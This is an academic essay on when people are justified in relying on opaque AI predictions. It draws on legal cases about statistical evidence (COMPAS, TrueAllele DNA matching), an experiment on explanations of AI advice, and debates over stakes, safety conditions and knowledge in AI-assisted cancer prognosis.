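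Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the conclusion of this track-record argument. Lange argues that the system may have missed something users know, and that its general success may lead them to assume it hasn't. They would also be giving up their own reasons without getting any in return. Lange thinks the output should count as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. By default, users should defer to a system with an established advantage over them, but they should withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange adds that few current systems will easily qualify for deference.

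When none of the rule's exceptions applies, the user simply defers, which looks more like discarding their own reasons than weighing them. Herbert would also struggle to apply the last exception. He knows that April worked abroad, but unless he can find out what information the system used, he can only guess whether that information included this. In this case, an explanation would help even someone who starts from reliability.

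### Statistics and the individual

Courts have long faced a related problem. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and the organisers can show that 990 of them did not pay. They sue one spectator, picked at random, with no other evidence. The probability that this person did not pay is 99 percent, far more than a civil court normally requires, yet it seems unjust to hold the person liable. Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher case. They call the evidence bare statistical evidence because it makes a claim about an individual probable only through the frequencies of a group.

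Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, ask whether software can offer courts anything better than bare statistical evidence. They use a similar case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell who stood aside. To explain what statistical evidence lacks here, they adopt Martin Smith's idea of normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the evidence together with the claim's truth needs less explanation than the evidence together with its falsity. If a video shows a particular prisoner attacking the guard and she did not do it, something must have gone wrong, such as someone tampering with the recording. If all we know is that 99 of 100 took part, and she turns out to be the one who didn't, no such explanation is needed, because one prisoner had to be the exception.

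The question is whether it would be appropriate to demand a further explanation, not which combination a particular judge happens to find normal. If the judge's own sense of what is normal settled the question, a biased judge could discount a woman's testimony merely by finding it unsurprising that women mislead courts.

The authors prefer this account to two older ones, on which good evidence must be causally connected to the crime, or must be such that it would not exist if the defendant were innocent. An honest but mistaken eyewitness fails both tests. A judge would therefore need to know whether the defendant did it before knowing what kind of evidence the testimony was. (They mention in a footnote that defenders of both accounts have replies.)

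### A risk score and a DNA match

In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged the six-year sentence he had received after allegedly taking part in a drive-by shooting. He had admitted only to lesser charges. The sentencing judge relied in part on COMPAS, commercial software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and an interview. Loomis objected that this violated his right to an individualised sentence. Justice Bradley conceded that COMPAS compares a person with a similar group and does not predict what that individual will do, but held that the judge had also used information about Loomis himself.

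Schmidt and colleagues worry that a judge may give such information too little weight when also shown an apparently objective score. They also argue that a severe sentence should not rest on the score alone. A person from a high-risk group may be low-risk, and should not bear extra punishment so that others can feel safer. If people expect a high score whatever they do, the prospect of a lighter sentence gives them no incentive to reform. The score also fails the normic test, because no explanation is needed if someone with a high score never reoffends.

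They contrast the score with testimony from a convict's mother, who says that he has been taking harder drugs, becoming less reliable and getting into more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, we would want to know why, perhaps because he had found religion or a steady relationship. But COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, and if these included the same facts about drugs and arrests, it is not obvious why his reform would need explaining after his mother's testimony but not after the score. They reply that filling in values on a list still treats him as an instance of a type, but leave open that better software might make individualised predictions.

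COMPAS also shows why appeals to reliability call for caution. Durán and Jongsma call it highly accurate in a footnote, but Schmidt and colleagues put its accuracy at about 65 percent.

They reach a different conclusion about DNA evidence. In 2012 police arrested Martell Chubbs for the rape and murder of a young woman in California in 1977, after his profile in a national database matched DNA from the scene. Nothing else connected him to the crime. One laboratory calculated that 1 in 10,000 Black people would match by chance. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury weighed these figures. Schmidt and her coauthors use *People v. Chubbs* to ask whether such a match could justify a conviction.

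They treat the roughly 800,000 Black men then in California as the possible suspects, so the odds that Chubbs was the source are 1 to 800,000 before the test. Multiplying by TrueAllele's figure gives odds of about 2 trillion to 1 that he was the source, a probability of more than 99.9999999999 percent. A court that infers his guilt directly from this number is still using bare statistical evidence, since very unlikely things sometimes happen.

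Schmidt and her co-authors propose that the court should reason from the match to its best explanation. If Chubbs left the DNA, one chain of events explains both the trace and the match. Otherwise someone else left it, and that person's profile matches his by an extraordinary coincidence. The first explanation is simpler and more coherent, and they argue that evidence always normically supports its best explanation, though Smith himself is more pessimistic about DNA evidence. They say the inference would fail if the probability were only 95 percent, because other people might well match and a chance match would be no great coincidence.

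However, moving from 95 percent to 99.9999999999 percent changes only the size of the coincidence, not the two causal stories. So this kind of support seems to depend mostly on probability. The authors accept that it may ultimately reduce to probability, and they name no threshold.

Under the test, the alleged crime must explain the evidence, but nobody has to be able to explain the software. COMPAS would still compare Loomis with a group even if it were perfectly transparent, while TrueAllele passes even though its code is a trade secret. But that result assumes that TrueAllele's figure is correct. If the same calculation uses the first laboratory's figure of 1 in 10,000, the probability that Chubbs was the source falls to just over 1 percent. A court has to know which figure to believe, and the paper acknowledges that a judge who cannot examine the software can only accept or reject its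 evidence. Independent testing might show which figure to believe without an explanation of each result, as Durán would expect.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had established the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that 75 percent of the advice was correct. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photos alone and from the technical details alone.

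Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. People who saw them followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for those who didn't. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the separate conclusions made people less likely to override wrong advice, lowering the rate from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. All four groups were right 62 to 67 percent of the time, less often than if they had always followed the model, much as the track-record argument implies.

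The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on overriding in either direction. It also did not test the kind of explanation Schmidt and her co-authors proposed in 2022. GPT-5.1 wrote a short case for its own verdict, and nobody checked whether this case was faithful or asked for the opposing considerations and their weights. The result does count against assuming that people given an explanation will notice when the system is wrong, as Herbert would have to. It does not count against Schmidt's view that reasonable trust requires being in a position to know that a system is trustworthy.

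Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many studies, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led them to accept more bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which lay people who saw explanations deferred too readily to AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. That fits Schmidt's remark that what people can do with an explanation depends on what they already know. Mishra and colleagues had excluded professional car dealers and appraisers, who are most likely to spot a bad argument about a car.

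## High stakes, knowledge and understanding, 2023 to 2026

In her 2023 paper on attenuators, Schmidt asks how high stakes can leave a belief unjustified even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment, and Schmidt assumes that it happens. This is a stronger claim than saying that a decision about treating cancer calls for more care than a decision about what to pay for a used car, which most people would agree with.

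### How stakes weaken reasons

Schmidt's main case is a standard one in this debate. Hannah and her wife Sarah drive to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their paychecks and see long lines inside. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she believes it will be open tomorrow. In the low-stakes version, they have no bills due and risk only a wasted trip. In the high-stakes version, a mortgage payment is due on Sunday, their account is nearly empty and they are close to losing their home. Schmidt supposes that Hannah's memory makes the probability of the bank opening 0.8 in both versions, yet Hannah seems justified in her belief only in the low-stakes one.

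One explanation is that high stakes raise the probability a belief needs, much as criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts. Schmidt doubts that anyone can say what probability is required when nothing is at stake, and without that baseline nobody can say how far high stakes raise it. She also objects to assessing the belief on its own, as this explanation does. If Hannah hears that the bank is about to announce its weekend hours, she has a reason to suspend judgment until then, even though the news is not evidence that the bank will be closed.

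Mark Schroeder offers another explanation, that the bad consequences of being wrong are themselves an epistemic reason against believing. Schmidt thinks this confuses practical reasons with epistemic ones. She imagines Dilek, a gameshow contestant who will lose a million dollars if she answers wrongly. Dilek has just enough evidence that 2100 is not a leap year, and she tends to press the button as soon as she believes an answer. The risk of losing the money gives her a practical reason to stop herself from forming the belief, but it seems odd to say that it counts against the belief as evidence would.

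On Schmidt's account, high stakes are attenuators, meaning that they weaken reasons. She asks how a perfectly virtuous reasoner, someone wise and careful, would treat Hannah's evidence. With a home at risk, this person would think harder about how the memory might be misleading. Perhaps it was a different day, or the bank opened that Saturday as an exception. The virtuous reasoner would give the memory less weight, and Schmidt concludes that it is a weaker reason for Hannah, whether or not Hannah is careful herself. The reasons for suspending judgment now outweigh it, even though the probability is still 0.8.

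This has the advantage that the mortgage never counts as evidence about opening hours. But Schmidt can't explain the virtuous reasoner's caution by saying that the memory has become a weaker reason, since on her account it is weaker because the virtuous reasoner would give it less weight. The reasoner's wisdom alone has to explain the caution. Philosophers who reject pragmatic encroachment can also describe the case more simply, by saying that Hannah's belief is as justified as before and that she would be foolish to bet her home on it. Schmidt leaves that dispute aside, so her account will mainly help readers who already think that stakes affect justification.

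### A prediction about breast cancer

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) apply the idea of high stakes to medicine. They consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that the belief he bases on its prediction isn't knowledge, even though he has evidence that the system is reliable and the belief may well be true.

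Four features of his situation combine to produce this result. AI systems sometimes malfunction. This one is opaque, so he can't follow how it reached its prediction and spot an error. He also can't check whether the prediction is correct, and a mistake could seriously harm the patient. Suppose the system reports a risk of 10 percent. If a fault had made it report 10 percent for a woman whose risk was really 30 percent, the doctor would have believed it just as readily. According to Schmidt and colleagues, he is therefore lucky if his belief is true, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

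Someone who relies on a system that is nearly always right can still be lucky, because luck in this sense doesn't require that success was improbable. Someone who believes, on the odds alone, that a lottery ticket will lose is almost certain to be right, yet many philosophers deny that this person knows it. Bare statistical evidence in court raises a similar problem. A doctor can learn from the system's good track record that few of its predictions are wrong, but not whether a particular prediction is one of them.

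Philosophers often explain such luck with a safety condition, which says that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. On the usual reading, this depends on the believer's actual situation. If the system works perfectly and nothing was close to going wrong, the doctor's belief is safe, even if he has no way of telling. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* relies on a version called Safety*. Its abstract states that the doctor's beliefs could easily be false "relative to the perspective of the medical doctor", despite his evidence that the system is reliable. So he can lack knowledge even when the system works perfectly, because from his point of view a fault is still a real possibility.

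The abstract leaves open exactly how the stakes enter into Safety*, but a footnote in Schmidt's 2023 paper suggests one way. There she considers using normic support, which she and her co-authors applied to evidence in court. If Hannah's home is at risk, the ways in which her memory could mislead her become more relevant, so the bank turning out to be closed would need less explanation. Likewise, a software fault might be a remote possibility for a doctor planning next month's appointments but a close one for a doctor deciding about chemotherapy. Schmidt didn't adopt this proposal in 2023, and connecting it with Safety* is an inference.

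Schmidt's earlier theory also gives a shorter argument that the doctor lacks knowledge. She holds that knowledge requires justification, so if high stakes weaken the doctor's reasons enough, that alone means he doesn't know. The argument from luck has the advantage that even a critic who thinks the doctor's belief is justified can accept it.

The paper also answers three objections and suggests practical ways to improve the doctor's position, though the abstract doesn't list them. Judging from the argument, a hospital could install a monitor that detects faults, obtain a second prediction from an independently built system, or give the doctor an explanation he can compare with the patient's records. Each would address the possibility of malfunction or the doctor's inability to check, but only the explanation would make the system less opaque.

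*Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Predict Risk of Recurrence*, a 2022 review of breast cancer systems, found no evidence that any of the systems it covered had entered clinical practice or been validated in a real-world setting. A doctor who used one of them then would have had weaker evidence of its reliability than the doctor in the example.

### Blood tests and drugs

Doctors rely on many things they don't understand. Few could explain in detail how a laboratory machine measures a hormone. The machine can also break down, and a wrong result can be disastrous. If the argument shows that the doctor gains no knowledge from the AI system, it may also show that doctors gain none from blood tests, which is hard to believe.

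The best reply is that laboratories have ways of catching faults. Technicians test samples whose values they already know, and a doctor who finds a result surprising can order the test again. Somebody also understands how the machine works, even if the doctor doesn't. Running an AI system again on the same data is less helpful, because a fault in the software may produce the same wrong answer twice. Checking the system's predictions against what happens to patients takes years when the question is whether cancer will come back.

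Drugs make a harder comparison, because sometimes nobody understands them well. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. They know from trials that it helps many patients, and they can watch how a particular patient responds. But the trials support only a general claim, so psychiatrists can at best expect that lithium will help the next patient.

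These comparisons suggest that the inability to check matters more to the argument than opacity. If a hospital could quickly detect every serious fault in its AI system, a doctor using it would be in much the same position as one using a blood test, even if the system were still opaque. If the hospital had no way to detect faults in its blood tests, we might well doubt that its doctors knew the results. Opacity matters because it removes one way of checking, and with current AI systems the other ways are often slow or missing.

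### What would make the belief false?

The doctor might believe that the cancer will not return, but he can be wrong about that even if the system has not malfunctioned. If the system correctly predicts a 10 percent risk for each of 100 patients, about 10 of them will have a recurrence. Even a fully transparent system would not let him tell which 10, so opacity can't be what prevents him from knowing.

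It is more charitable to take his belief to be about the risk itself. One patient's outcome wouldn't show that a prediction of 10 percent was wrong, so we have to look at groups of patients. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, distinguishes a model's performance (how well it predicts) from its calibration (how reliable its probabilities are). If a system is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the patients to whom it assigns a 10 percent risk have a recurrence.

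Calibration doesn't quite settle an individual's risk, because a patient belongs to many groups at once. Her cancer may return in 10 percent of women with her kind of tumour but 25 percent of those who also have her family history. The doctor also needs to know whether the figure assumes that she has chemotherapy. Simpson was commenting on a study that found that even models with good performance and calibration could make patients worse off. This could happen, for example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, who then do badly and appear to confirm the prediction.

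A malfunction can clearly make a belief about risk false. If the system misreads the size of the tumour, it may put the patient in the wrong group. So the argument works best for beliefs about risk, but its defenders need to say which group determines the correct risk figure.

### Acting on a probability

A doctor has to advise his patient even if he doesn't know her risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients at her stage have an average risk of 20 percent, that chemotherapy would halve it, and that she considers the harm of chemotherapy as bad as 6 percentage points of extra risk. Chemotherapy is then worth having if her risk without it is above 12 percent. Without the system, the doctor should recommend it, because it would cut the average risk by 10 points. But the system predicts a risk of 10 percent for her, which chemotherapy would reduce by only 5 points, so he should advise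 against it.

Now let *m* be the probability that the system has malfunctioned. Suppose that in this case its prediction is worthless and he should fall back on the average of 20 percent. Her overall risk, in percent, is then

10(1 − *m*) + 20*m* = 10 + 10*m*.

If *m* is 0.05, her risk is 10.5 percent and chemotherapy would remove 5.25 points, which is still too little to justify its harm. The advice changes only if *m* is above 0.2. A doctor with good reason to think that faults are rarer than one in five can therefore rightly advise against chemotherapy without knowing that her risk is 10 percent. He can't do the calculation if he has no idea how common faults are. The advice also depends on how the patient weighs the harm of chemotherapy. If she considered it equal to only 4 points, she should have the treatment even if the system were working perfectly.

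Hannah can easily avoid the danger by standing in line, but the doctor has no safe option, because needless chemotherapy is harmful too. Suspending judgment about the risk wouldn't tell him what to advise. Schmidt's 2023 paper mentions Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's principle that you know something only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true. Hannah fails this test when her home is at risk, but the doctor passes it when *m* is 0.05, since treating the risk as exactly 10 percent leads to the same advice. At least by this test, high stakes alone don't show that he lacks knowledge.

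Doctors may have a duty to follow a system whose predictions they can't know to be true. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have a *prima facie* obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. They worry about how this fits with patient-centred medicine when the systems are black boxes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) notes that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. A court would ask whether the doctor's decision-making as a whole fell short of what one could reasonably expect, which concerns the doctor's conduct more than their knowledge.

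Knowledge seems to matter more for what the doctor tells the patient. If he says "your risk is 10 percent," he presents the figure as something he knows, which he doesn't do if he says "the program estimates 10 percent, and I can't check it." *Beyond Automation* (2026), on medical responsibility, argues that patients can't meaningfully consent if doctors give them information with unjustified certainty. It recommends asking whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge for this decision and this patient. If Schmidt and her co-authors are right, the doctor should often choose the second wording, even when his advice would be the same.

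### Does knowledge require safety?

In *Epistemic luck*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that knowledge excludes a certain kind of luck but thinks safety conditions have the wrong structure to capture it. Some truths, such as those that follow from the laws of nature, could not easily have been otherwise. Any true belief about them is safe, however badly someone arrived at it. Suppose a student makes two mistakes in a calculation that happen to cancel out. The answer is correct and could not have been different, so the student's belief is safe, but it isn't knowledge.

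Defenders of safety usually reply that safety depends on whether the student's method could easily have produced a false belief, and it could have. Safety* might treat such cases differently. Someone who guesses the answer to a sum has no grounds for excluding the other answers, so from that person's perspective the belief could easily be false, even though the sum has only one correct answer. But the student whose mistakes cancel out may be confident in the calculation, and then it is less clear that a condition tied to the student's perspective gives the right result.

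The appeal to perspective also needs a limit on which possibilities of error count, since almost anyone can think of a way they might be wrong. Nobody would know much if every such possibility counted, but if only probable ones did, the doctor's evidence of reliability would seem to be enough. High stakes are supposed to help set this limit. The argument therefore depends on the disputed idea that two doctors with the same evidence and equally reliable systems can differ in what they know because one doctor, or that doctor's patient, has more to lose.

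### What understanding adds

None of this implies that justified belief requires understanding. Klaus was justified in believing that his sister was asleep, even if he had no idea how hearing works. The 2025 argument doesn't imply that all knowledge requires understanding either, since opacity is only one of the four features that together prevent the doctor from knowing the patient's risk. If the hospital had another way to exclude faults, the doctor could perhaps know the risk without understanding the prediction.

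Understanding isn't sufficient for that knowledge either. The doctor might see exactly how the system got from a tumour size of 9 millimetres to a low risk, even though the tumour measures 29. The explanation is useful here because he can compare its number with the one in the pathology report.

An explanation may also help a doctor become better at his job. *Critical Engagement*, an article on transparency in healthcare, argues that doctors should be able to treat an AI model somewhat like a colleague, assessing the reasons for its judgment and revising their own accordingly. A doctor who learns that a model gave great weight to a feature he usually ignores might look into that feature and treat later patients differently. A prediction without an explanation could improve his decision about one patient but would teach him little he could apply to the next. It is uncertain whether doctors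 would use explanations this way, since the explanations in the used-car experiment did not make people noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice.

Schmidt has also asked whether understanding itself depends on the stakes. PhilPeople lists her chapter *Stakes and Understanding the Decisions of Artificial Intelligent Systems* as forthcoming in a volume co-edited by Durán, the defender of computational reliabilism. In the abstract she supports the idea with a pair of cases and says she is particularly interested in "outright understanding why". Understanding comes in degrees, but we also say without qualification that someone understands why something happened, and she thinks the stakes affect this unqualified understanding.

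To illustrate what this could mean, suppose a student and a doctor both read that a system predicted a high risk mainly because the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The student is practising on old records, and we might say she understands why the system made its prediction. The doctor is about to recommend chemotherapy, and we might say he doesn't yet understand, because he can't tell how much the patient's age mattered or whether a smaller tumour would have changed the prediction.

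The natural explanation for the difference is that high stakes raise the degree of understanding someone needs to understand outright. That would be a threshold view of the kind Schmidt criticised for belief, and it would raise her question again about where the threshold lies when nothing is at stake. One could also resist the intuition. The student and the doctor grasp the same facts, so perhaps they understand the prediction equally well, but the doctor needs to understand it better.

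In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) argues that how much of a problem opacity poses is tied to non-epistemic values, which are values other than truth and knowledge, such as fairness and avoiding harm. Sullivan supports this by examining three stages of the modelling process. Both philosophers therefore deny that every system needs the same amount of transparency, but Sullivan's claim doesn't require Schmidt's. A hospital could insist on fuller explanations for cancer predictions than for appointment scheduling because mistakes about cancer do more harm, without supposing that a doctor understands the same explanation less when a patient's life depends on it.
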